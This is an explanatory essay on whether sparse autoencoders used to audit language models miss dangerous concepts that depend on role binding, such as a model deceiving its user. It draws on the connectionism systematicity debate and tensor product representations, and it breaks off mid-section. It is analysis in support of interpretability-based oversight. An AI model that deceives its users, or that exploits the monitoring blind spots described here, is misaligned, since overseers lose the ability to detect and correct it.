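# Whether safety-relevant concepts hide in compositional structure that dictionary learning misses

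## How sparse autoencoders work and how a concept can be missed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. These states are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a very large learned catalogue. Ideally, a person can name the concept each entry represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science or insecure code. Learning such a catalogue from data is called dictionary learning, and SAEs are the usual way to do it for language models. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks do what they do.

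Safety researchers took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because a catalogue of a model's concepts might include the dangerous ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found entries related to deception and power-seeking among millions of others. In February 2026, Anthropic tried SAEs as one of several tools in its alignment assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

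Some concepts depend on how their parts fit together, which a list of the parts doesn't show. "The model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model" contain the same three ideas, but the first describes an AI system misbehaving and the second describes a person tricking a chatbot, which happens every day. If an autoencoder identifies only which ideas are present, anyone relying on it to monitor a model will confuse the two.

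### From activations to features

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds one vector per token, called an activation, which is typically thousands of numbers long. Templeton and colleagues took activations halfway through the model from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

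Most work on these vectors starts from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. A feature here is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it. In the notation of Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*,

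$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

where $x$ is the activation, $m$ is the number of features, $v_i$ is a vector of length one pointing in the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present (usually zero). McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example with two numbers, folding the strength into the vector. If *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], then *dogs jump* is [2.6, 1.5].

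The linear representation hypothesis combines claims of different strength. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates the idea that features add up and grow by scaling from the idea that each feature is a single line. He considers the first idea the important one. Some features seem to need several dimensions, and researchers have found circular ones in real language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis (some concepts are linear) from a strong one (all are). The weak version has plenty of support. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activations, and adding a vector to an activation can change a model's behavior in predictable ways. The strong version fails for at least some networks, and a dictionary of directions can be complete only where the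 strong version holds.

A model represents far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit in the extra features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a small network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then rebuild all five. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were always active, but when they were rarely active it kept more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular.

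This packing makes reading a feature less accurate. We read feature $i$ by taking the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction, $a_i \approx \langle x, v_i\rangle$, and every other active feature whose direction is not quite perpendicular adds a little error, called interference. The error stays small when few features are active at once. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, describes the trade-off in terms of combinations. A set of $m$ on-off units can store only about $m$ features if every combination of features may occur, but a number exponential in $m$ if the features never occur together. Real networks are somewhere in between, and they can store extra features because some combinations hardly ever occur.

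Some researchers dispute the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic examples, such as a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. After ordinary improvements to that model's architecture, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. For language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that single neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. If they are right, researchers may not need a second network to separate the first one's concepts. The problem of telling who deceives whom would remain, because it comes from adding vectors, and addition ignores order even when each vector lines up with a neuron.

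### The autoencoder

Training an SAE amounts to guessing the directions $v_i$ from a large sample of activations, with no labels to say what any of them means. The version that Templeton and colleagues used has two layers. The encoder computes a strength for each entry $i$ in the catalogue:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The vector $w_i$ and the number $b_i$ are learned, and ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

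$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $F$ is the number of entries in the catalogue, $d_i$ is the direction that entry $i$ adds when active, and $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant offset. The formula has the same form as the hypothesis above, with $d_i$ and $f_i$ as the autoencoder's estimates of $v_i$ and $a_i$. An entry, together with its strength and direction, is called a *latent*. Many papers also call latents "features", which can lead readers to assume that the estimates are correct.

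Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over the sampled activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active latent in proportion to the length of what it contributes, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy the charge is. (Without the factor $\|d_i\|_2$ the autoencoder could dodge the charge by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.)

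The sparsity penalty is needed because the catalogue has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so there are endless ways to write any one activation as a sum, nearly all of them meaningless. The penalty selects sums with few, small terms, on the unproven assumption that these match the network's own features. In the *dogs jump* example, separate latents for the two words contribute lengths of about 2.0 and 1.9, for a total penalty of 3.9, while a single latent for the whole phrase would contribute a length of 3.0. The penalty alone therefore favours a latent for the phrase, provided that the phrase occurs often enough to justify a place in a catalogue of fixed size.

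*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses two later designs that handle sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each input and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold, below which it stays at zero, and penalizes the number of active latents regardless of their strength. Both avoid the original penalty's side effect of making the strengths too small. All these variants still describe an activation as a short weighted sum.

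Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

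Training does not label the latents. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages on which it fires most strongly and writes a description. The training loss does not measure whether that description is right or whether the latent matches anything the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovery of the network's actual features as separate from reconstruction and sparsity, and as needing its own tests.

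### Why a sum loses track of who did what

Take the two sentences about deception and suppose that a network stored each as the plain sum of its word features. Some made-up numbers will do. Let *model* be [2, 0, 1], *deceives* be [1, 1, 0] and *user* be [0, 1, 1]. Then "the model deceives the user" comes to

$$[2,0,1] + [1,1,0] + [0,1,1] = [3,2,2]$$

and "the user deceives the model" comes to [3, 2, 2] as well. More dimensions or better-chosen vectors would not help, since a sum is the same in any order. McCoy and colleagues make the point with cats chasing dogs and dogs chasing cats, and note that the same goes for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or for "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

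Language models can answer questions about who deceived whom, so at some layer and token they must represent more than the sum of the elements. They need a way to attach each element to the position it occupies. The element (*user*) is the *filler*, the position (the one who deceives) is the *role*, and attaching one to the other is *binding*.

One simple way to bind a filler to a role is to give each pair its own feature. *User-as-deceiver* and *user-as-deceived* would then be two unrelated directions, and the two sentences would get different sums. Olah's note describes a code like this for coloured shapes, with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. Four colours and four shapes take sixteen neurons. Separate neurons for colours and shapes need only eight, but the same ones would be active for a red circle beside a blue square as for a blue circle beside a red square. McCoy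 and colleagues doubt that language models rely on pair features, because a network would have to learn an enormous number of them, one for each word in each position. They argue instead for tensor products, a systematic way of combining a filler vector with a role vector.

A *pair latent* is an SAE latent that stands for one filler in one role. If the right pair latents are active, an auditor could quickly tell the two sentences apart.

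### Four ways to miss a concept

Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary for "the model deceives the user" and finds nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the cause could be the researcher's choice of activations, the limits built into the dictionary, the training data, or the encoder. For a structured concept, it helps to separate four cases because they need different remedies.

**The activation does not carry the concept.** The model may never have worked out who is deceiving whom, or it may hold the answer at a different layer or token. SAEs take one token position at a time, as Anthropic noted in June 2026 when describing how unwieldy they are on long transcripts, and a relation that exists only between two tokens' activations will not show up in either one alone. The standard check is a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train with labels to read a chosen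 property from activations. If the probe works on fresh examples, the information is there, but if it fails, the information might still be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. A successful probe also does not show that the property has its own feature. Olah observes that a probe for "red" would work perfectly on the code with one neuron per coloured shape, although nothing in that code is a feature for red.

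**A model can represent a concept that no latent matches.** According to Anthropic, Claude could answer questions about street intersections in San Francisco and knew of small coffee shops there, but a dictionary of 13 million latents had latents for only some of the city's neighbourhoods. Olah roughly estimated that the model had at least a hundred times as many features still to find. Coverage also depends on the training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chat transcripts have them. The autoencoder's settings matter too. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 known features with $k$ at 20, but only 23.4% of the same features with $k$ at 50.

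**Latents exist, but they are split or carry the wrong label.** A larger dictionary often divides one concept among several latents, replacing a general latent for cats with separate ones for Siamese and Persian cats. In a more troublesome variant called absorption, a latent that seems to mean "begins with *e*" fires on almost every such word but not on *elephant*, because a more specific elephant latent fires instead. An auditor who takes the missing activation to mean that the concept is absent will be wrong. Labels add further errors, since a description based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly is a guess about the rest. Templeton and colleagues could check whether a concept was present when its latent fired. They had much more difficulty measuring whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present, which is what matters when looking for danger.

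Each part of the sentence has a latent, but no latent represents how the parts are connected. Clean latents for *model*, *user* and *deceives* would all fire on both sentences. If the underlying activations differ, the difference may end up in the portion that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, or in slight shifts in the strengths of latents with other names. An auditor who reads labels would not check either place.

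The way the network binds fillers to roles determines how much this last case differs from an ordinary missing latent. If each filler-role pair has a fixed direction, an SAE can in principle learn a latent for the pair, and more data might close a gap in the dictionary. Wattenberg and Viégas also discuss mechanisms in which the network links two things with a matching tag. The tag could be effectively random from one text to the next, which would leave a dictionary with no stable direction to learn.

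The phrase "dark matter" has caused some confusion because three groups have used it for different things. Anthropic used it for rare features that no dictionary had yet extracted. Engels and colleagues use it for the variance in activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct, whatever the cause. Wattenberg and Viégas use it for features, and relations between features, that standard methods can't find because of how the network combines features. A finding about one of these doesn't necessarily apply to the others. For example, an SAE could reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still give an auditor no readable sign of who is deceiving whom.

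### The argument

The worry about hidden combinations can now take the form of an argument with four premises.

1. Language models represent structured content by binding fillers to roles.
2. Sparse autoencoders fail to recover these bindings.
3. Some dangerous concepts are rare bindings: what makes them dangerous is how common parts are joined, and the particular joining seldom occurs in the data.
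4. The other methods in use would not catch them.

Therefore a dangerous concept can be active inside a model and go unseen.

Several of these premises are ambiguous. In the second, "fail to recover" could mean that no single latent stands for the pair, or it could make the much stronger claim that nobody could work out the binding from all the latents together. The weaker kind of failure is enough to cause problems for a monitoring tool that shows people a list of labelled latents, but only the stronger kind would cause problems for a classifier that takes every latent's strength as input.

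The premise about danger supports the argument only for concepts that are both relational and rare. Some relational concepts are common, such as a user asking a model for help, so rarity gives no reason to expect them to be missing from the dictionary. If a rare concept is not relational, such as the name of an obscure toxin, its absence is the familiar problem of a dictionary that is too small.

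The premise about other methods covers a growing list, which includes linear probes and the single neurons that Shone and Dunlap use to detect harmful text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents autoencoders that turn an activation into a written description and then try to rebuild the activation from the words. Another method is to read what a model writes while it reasons. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports growing concern at Anthropic that this method will become less effective as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Over the past year, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from reverse-engineering whole networks towards work of more immediate use to safety, including monitoring misalignment that a model does not verbalize.

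## The systematicity debate

In the 1980s, cognitive scientists were already arguing about whether neural networks can represent structure. Connectionists proposed networks of simple, interconnected units as models of the human mind. The older, classical view was that thinking works like a conventional computer, by applying rules to symbols. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks could not explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether a vector can have meaningful parts, which SAEs are designed to find.

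### The argument against networks

Both camps agreed that minds represent the world, but they disagreed about how one representation relates to another. In a connectionist network, as Fodor and Pylyshyn describe it, a unit or group of units stands for something, and units are related only causally, with activity in one raising or lowering activity in another. To get from "A and B" to "A", the network needs a connection between the unit for "A and B" and the unit for "A". A classical machine stores the expression "A&B", which physically contains the expression "A", and applies a rule that copies out the first part of anything with the form "P&Q". The same rule works on expressions the machine has never processed before.

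The argument uses four notions that are easy to confuse. A representation has *constituent structure* when its parts are also representations, as the name "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". Spreading a concept over a thousand neurons doesn't give it constituents, because the individual neurons may not represent anything. Defining a concept doesn't give it constituents either. The definition of "cup" might include "has a handle", but that phrase is not part of the word "cup".

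*Productivity* is the capacity to think an unlimited number of different thoughts with finite resources. Nobody lives long enough to do so, so the claim rests on the idealization that our limits come from memory and time, not from our knowledge of the language. Two leading connectionists, Rumelhart and McClelland, rejected this idealization. They cited "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", a grammatical sentence that almost nobody can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with a line in the style of "This Is the House That Jack Built", which also nests clauses but is easy to follow. They then set productivity aside because they thought they could reach the same conclusion from a weaker premise.

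That premise was *systematicity*. A system, even a finite one, is systematic if being able to represent "A deceives B" brings with it the ability to represent "B deceives A". Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a speaker of English with a tourist who has memorized part of a phrase book. The tourist may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the same held for animals, and were "prepared to bet" that few creatures could learn to pick the picture with the larger square but not the one with the larger triangle.

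*Compositionality* means that a word contributes roughly the same meaning to every sentence it appears in. The idiom "kicked the bucket" is an exception, so knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help much in understanding it. Without compositionality, two sentences could share all their words and still have unrelated meanings.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument then runs as follows.

1. Thought is systematic.
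2. A classical system explains why. It builds "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" from the same parts by the same rules, so a system that can build one can build the other.
3. A network without constituents does not explain it. Having a unit for one of these thoughts is no reason to have a unit for the other.
4. A network can have constituents, and processes that respond to them, but only by implementing a classical system, as the circuits of a computer do.

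Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, though it may well be one at the level of neurons.

A connectionist might reply that one can simply give any network with a unit for "A deceives B" a unit for "B deceives A" too. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this and objected that it makes systematicity compatible with networks but doesn't explain it. An explanation would need a mechanism that rules out networks with only one of the two units, and the only such mechanism they knew of was classical architecture. The fourth premise is weaker than the others because it depends on nobody finding another mechanism. Fodor and Pylyshyn also wrote that there were no serious proposals for giving networks constituents. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had made numerous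 attempts to do this, so structured representation couldn't be what divided the two sides.

### What pair features cost

The 1988 paper also contains an early criticism of pair features, which give each filler-role pair its own unrelated direction. Some connectionists had suggested representing "John loves Mary" as the set of features *John-subject*, *loves* and *Mary-object*. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that only the labels have parts. The label *John-subject* contains the name "John", but the unit it labels has no corresponding part and would work the same way if the label were gibberish. *John-subject* is no more closely related to *John-object* than to *has-a-handle*. A network that uses such features may happen to be systematic, but the features don't explain why. Similarly, if someone labels one SAE latent "user as deceiver" and another "user as deceived", the shared words in the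 labels don't show that the latents themselves share anything.

Their other objection was that pair features fail when there are two events at once. "The model deceives the tester and the user helps the developer" has the same features as "the user deceives the tester and the model helps the developer": model-as-agent, user-as-agent, deceives, helps, tester-as-patient and developer-as-patient. (The agent is whoever acts, and the patient is whoever the action affects.) An auditor with a perfect set of pair latents would know that there is a deception and an act of help, but not whether the model is the deceiver or the helper, or whether the tester is deceived or helped.

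More specific features, such as *agent of a deceiving of the tester*, would fix this, but too many would be needed. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the number would approach the number of sentences in the language, and they cited the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Language models have somewhat less trouble with this than the networks of 1988 did, because they have a separate activation at every token, so two events need not share a vector. But activations at later tokens often have to carry information about everything that came before, so the problem recurs there.

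### Whether a vector can have parts

The main reply came from the connectionist cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. His *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) described networks whose numbers correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Patterns made of these features could have other patterns as parts. For instance, one could subtract the pattern for "can without coffee" from the pattern for "can with coffee" and treat the remainder as a representation of coffee. Smolensky accepted that "tree with coffee" minus "tree without coffee" would leave a different remainder. On his account, the constituents were real but varied with context.

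Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that this variation would spoil reasoning. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. If it means three merely similar things, someone has to explain what kind of similarity keeps the inference valid, and they saw no proposal that explained this. Smolensky's later work was harder for them to criticize. His tensor product representations bind fillers to roles by multiplication and add up the results, and under suitable conditions one can recover each filler exactly.

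In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) answered that such constituents are not there. In a classical representation, the parts are present whenever the whole is, so nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "Mary". A network that holds a sum of vectors holds only the total, which for "the model deceives the user" in the earlier example was [3, 2, 2]. We can say that [2, 0, 1] for *model* is part of that total, but we could equally split it into [1, 1, 1] and [2, 1, 1], which stand for nothing. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that constituents that are not there can't cause anything, and so can't explain why thought is systematic. They also held that systematicity has to follow from a theory of the mind as a matter of law, so it isn't enough for some tensor product networks to be systematic if a designer could just as easily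 build one that is not.

The point about causes has a fairly good answer. Leaving aside some rescaling, the next layer of a network usually begins by multiplying the activation by a matrix $M$. If the activation is the sum of two vectors $u$ and $v$, then

$$M(u+v) = Mu + Mv$$

and $u$ makes its own contribution to what follows, even though no unit holds $u$ separately. This alone doesn't show that $u$ is a constituent, because the equation holds for every way of splitting the total, including the meaningless ones. A real constituent should also recur. The network should add the same vector whenever the user is the one deceived, and later layers should respond to that vector in the same way. Researchers can test this by subtracting the vector, adding another and observing what the network does. McCoy and colleagues did so with current language models, and the models' behaviour usually changed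 as predicted. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection has in this way become something that experiments can bear on, which it was not in 1990.

The demand for a law is harder for both sides to meet than it looks. A designer can build an unsystematic symbol system too, by giving it one list of nouns that can be subjects and a different list that can be objects. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage of treating subject and object phrases as different kinds, but this is a fact about children and doesn't follow from the idea of a symbol system alone. For systematicity to follow, the classical theory also needs the extra assumption that the grammar has a single category of noun phrase.

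Neither camp persuaded the other. In 1994, *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major supporter of the classical view was known to have conceded in print that connectionists had found a non-classical explanation. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still maintained that Smolensky's solution did not work. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, used tensor products to argue that connectionists can account for systematicity without implementing a classical architecture. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* took a middle position, holding that the 1988 argument fails but that the networks critics had offered as counterexamples do not refute its conclusion. Other critics denied that thought is systematic. In *Systematicity redux* (2009), McLaughlin responded by trying to define systematicity clearly enough to show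 that thought is systematic.

### Three positions on symbols

The participants' views fall roughly into three groups. *Eliminativists* hold that the success of neural networks lets us drop symbols from theories of the mind. They think symbolic descriptions may be useful summaries, but that they don't describe the processes that produce behaviour and often mislead. *Implementationalists*, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can match the abilities of a symbol system only by implementing one. They accept networks as an account of the hardware.

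*Limitivism* is the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit, perhaps with unlimited training or size, and realize them only approximately in practice. Smolensky holds this view, and McCoy and colleagues favour it. On this view, symbols help explain what a network does, which eliminativists deny, but the explanation is never exact. The boundary with eliminativism is not sharp, and some of Smolensky's contemporaries read his 1988 paper as a manifesto for getting rid of symbols.

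McCoy and colleagues support limitivism by pointing out that their symbolic approximations of language models usually reproduce the models' behaviour but sometimes fail. The failures alone are weak evidence for limitivism, because the network could be only roughly symbolic, or it could be exactly symbolic and the researchers chose slightly wrong fillers and roles. The successes are clearer evidence against eliminativism, at least for the arithmetic, logic, code and sentences the group studied.

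The three views have different implications for inspecting a model. If implementationalists are right, a correct list of symbols and positions would account for everything relevant in an activation. If limitivists are right, even the best list would leave part of the activation unexplained. McCoy and colleagues think this remainder might be noise but more likely gives networks abilities that a purely symbolic system lacks, in which case an auditor couldn't safely ignore it. If eliminativists are right, named concepts are the wrong units to look for, and an SAE could describe the wrong thing even if every latent had a readable label.

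### Behaviour and what produces it

A system can behave systematically without having systematic representations. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, explain this with a toy language that the philosopher Gareth Evans devised. Its ten names and ten predicates form a hundred sentences, each saying that one named thing has one property. One speaker could know what the twenty words mean and how to combine them, while another could have memorized the hundred sentences separately. Both would understand the whole language, and no test using only those sentences could tell them apart.

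Evans saw two ways to tell whether speakers understand sentences compositionally. An investigator could look inside the speakers for compositional structure, or could introduce a new name in one sentence and check whether each speaker understood it in the others. Machine learning researchers have mostly used the second method. They train a network on some combinations and test it on others that they held back.

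In an early example, Lake and Baroni (2018) trained networks to turn simple commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into two walking actions. The networks did very well on held-out commands that resembled the training commands. But when "jump" appeared in training only on its own, they almost always failed on combinations such as "jump twice", even though they handled "walk twice" and "run twice". Kim and Linzen (2020) found something similar for grammatical roles, as McCoy and colleagues recount. Networks whose training data contained the word *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. This is close to the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted.

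Later work showed that not all networks fail this way. In 2023, Lake and Baroni obtained human-like generalization from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, then worked out how a model of this kind does it. Each problem in their task comes with a few examples in an invented code. For example, *A* might mean red, *B* blue and *D* pink, while "B S D" produces pink, blue, pink. *S* must then mean to output the item after it, the item before it, and the item after it again, so "A S B" produces blue, red, blue. The code changes with each problem but the network's weights stay fixed, so the network has to work out each new code from the examples.

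After training on 10,000 problems, the model solved 94% of 2,000 new ones. Each symbol's meaning and each instruction might have appeared in training, but never the whole combination. Tang and colleagues traced the result to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. These heads first replace the items in the example with their positions, here third, first, third. They then attach the positions to the items in the new question and read the items out in that order. Because the model represents an item's position separately from its identity, the same procedure works for any colours. When the researchers edited the relevant activations, the output changed as this account predicts.

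So ordinary training can produce a network that generalizes systematically by reusing parts. But the model is tiny, with two layers to read the problem and two to write the answer, and the test problems followed the same rules as the training problems. The result also doesn't settle the systematicity debate, because Tang and colleagues describe the circuit as mirroring symbolic execution, and an implementationalist would say that their view predicted this.

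Systematicity might come from training even if nobody builds it in. Training on thousands of problems with different codes rewards a procedure that works for all of them, not memorization of any one code. Researchers call this *metalearning*, or learning to learn. Russin and colleagues argue that the training of large language models is partly metalearning too, since text constantly introduces new names and conventions that a model must pick up on the spot. This would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a mechanism, although the mechanism would lie in the training rather than the architecture. It also makes the failures of 2018 a poor guide to current models. However, a large model's success on an odd sentence is weaker evidence of systematicity than it seems, because the same combination may have appeared in its vast training text.

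### Compositional representations without generalization

The opposite mismatch is possible as well: a network's representations may be compositional although it does not generalize to new combinations. McCoy and colleagues raise this possibility because they find compositional representations in so many networks, while a long line of studies, some as recent as 2025, reports poor generalization. They illustrate it with word2vec, a model from 2013 that assigns a vector to each word. Researchers had found that its vectors support a kind of arithmetic:

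$$v_{king} - v_{man} + v_{woman} \approx v_{queen}$$

In word2vec, the vector for *queen* appears to have a part for royalty and a part for being female. (Later studies questioned how well the vector arithmetic works, and McCoy and colleagues assume it only for the sake of argument.) Word2vec is a lookup table with a separate entry for each word, and nothing in its design forces related words to have related vectors. The pattern arises because training adjusts every entry to fit how people use the word.

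If the word *queen* is removed from the training text, the arithmetic still gives a sensible location for it, but training never updates the vector for *queen*, so nothing would move it there. The regular pattern among the words in the training text doesn't extend to the missing word.

McCoy and colleagues leave open whether anything like this happens in a language model, which is much more than a lookup table. If it does, an experiment that finds orderly bindings in a model is evidence about combinations that appeared often enough in training. It doesn't show that the model would represent very rare combinations in the same orderly way.

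### Where a combination could hide

This matters for dangerous concepts that are rare. If a model learned each filler-role pair separately, like the speaker with a hundred memorized sentences, "model as deceiver" would be a feature with its own direction. An SAE might miss it, as it might any rare feature, but the concept would not be hidden in compositional structure. If the model is instead like word2vec, common pairs follow a pattern, but a pair absent from training may have no usable representation. In that case, an auditor who found nothing would be correct, at least until further training supplied the missing examples.

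The worry about hidden combinations is strongest for a systematic model. Such a model could represent "the model deceives the user" the first time it needed to, from parts it had learned elsewhere, even if an SAE trained on the same text had no reason to give that combination its own latent. But a systematic model also gives an inspection tool the most structure to use. The parts must affect later layers consistently for the model to use them, and a suitable tool should be able to read anything that later layers can. If the parts recur, researchers could estimate the representation of the rare combination from common ones, such as a user deceiving someone and a model helping someone, before seeing an example of it.

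## Ways to bind vectors together

A sum of word vectors doesn't record who deceived whom. Several schemes developed since the 1980s preserve this information by multiplying vectors before adding them. They differ in how many dimensions the resulting vector has, how much noise they add, and whether one can compute the vector for a pair that has never occurred.

### Tensor products

The standard scheme comes from Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). Each filler has a vector $f$ and each role has a vector $r$. Their tensor product $f \otimes r$ is a table with the number $f_i r_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$, so a filler of $d_f$ numbers and a role of $d_r$ numbers make a table of $d_f \times d_r$ numbers. A whole structure is the sum of its pairs:

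$$T = \sum_k f_k \otimes r_k$$

For the deception example, let *model* be (1, 0) and *user* be (0, 1), and let the roles *agent* and *patient* also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). (The verb would need a role of its own, which would only make the tables bigger.) "The model deceives the user" is then

$$\text{model}\otimes\text{agent} + \text{user}\otimes\text{patient} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

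and "the user deceives the model" is

$$\text{user}\otimes\text{agent} + \text{model}\otimes\text{patient} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The parts are the same but the sums differ. To find out who the agent is, we multiply each matrix by the agent vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \text{model}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \text{user}$$

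This step is unbinding. It is so easy here because the two roles are perpendicular and have length one. In general, each role $r_k$ needs an unbinding vector $u_k$ (its *dual* vector), whose inner product with $r_k$ is 1 and with every other role in the structure is 0. Then

$$T u_k = \sum_j f_j \,(r_j \cdot u_k) = f_k$$

and the filler comes out exactly, as long as each role holds only one filler. Dual vectors exist when the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) gives the recipe: put the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix and invert it, and the rows of the inverse are the duals.

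Suppose *patient* is (0.6, 0.8) instead, so the roles overlap. "The model deceives the user" becomes a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is the model vector plus 0.6 times the user vector. Multiplying it by the dual vector for *agent*, (1, −0.75), gives (1, 0), which is the model vector alone.

Smolensky calls it self-addressing unbinding when the role vector itself is used in place of its dual. The other fillers leak into the result, each in proportion to the cosine of the angle between its role and the one being unbound (if the roles are equally long). Researchers use this shortcut anyway because it is quick. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) found it accurate enough for its purposes.

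Exact unbinding has a price, since $n$ independent roles need at least $n$ dimensions. A network with more roles than that has to put up with leaks. For random role vectors of length one in $N$ dimensions, Smolensky calculates an average leak of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi (N-1)}}$$

from each other role, which is about 0.025 for $N = 1000$. At that rate the leaks add up to the size of the correct answer after about 40 pairs. This is a cautious estimate because it ignores the fact that leaks of opposite sign cancel. There is also no sharp limit. Each additional pair makes the answers a little worse, whereas a computer with 40 registers simply has no place for a forty-first item.

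The tensor product can also be multiplied by a filler instead of a role, which gives the role that the filler occupies. An auditor could use this to find the model's role in a sentence without naming a role first. If the model occupies two roles, the result is the sum of both role vectors.

An activation is a vector of fixed length, not a table. McCoy and colleagues therefore pass the table through a linear map $W$ and add a constant:

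$$E = W\Big(\sum_k f_k \otimes r_k\Big) + b$$

Laying the rows of the table end to end would restrict the table's dimensions too much. For example, because 127 is prime, an activation of 127 numbers could only come from a 127-by-1 table, which would leave a single number for either the fillers or the roles. The map $W$ also allows stretching and rotation, which can change every number in a vector without changing which structures a network can tell apart. If $W$ outputs fewer numbers than the table holds, exact unbinding may no longer be possible. It remains possible if $W$ sends no nonzero combination of the pairs in use to zero, because another linear map can then undo $W$.

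### One matrix for each role

Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme that keeps the vector at its original length from the start. It gives each position a matrix, and represents the ordered pair of $x$ and $y$ as

$$z = Ax + By$$

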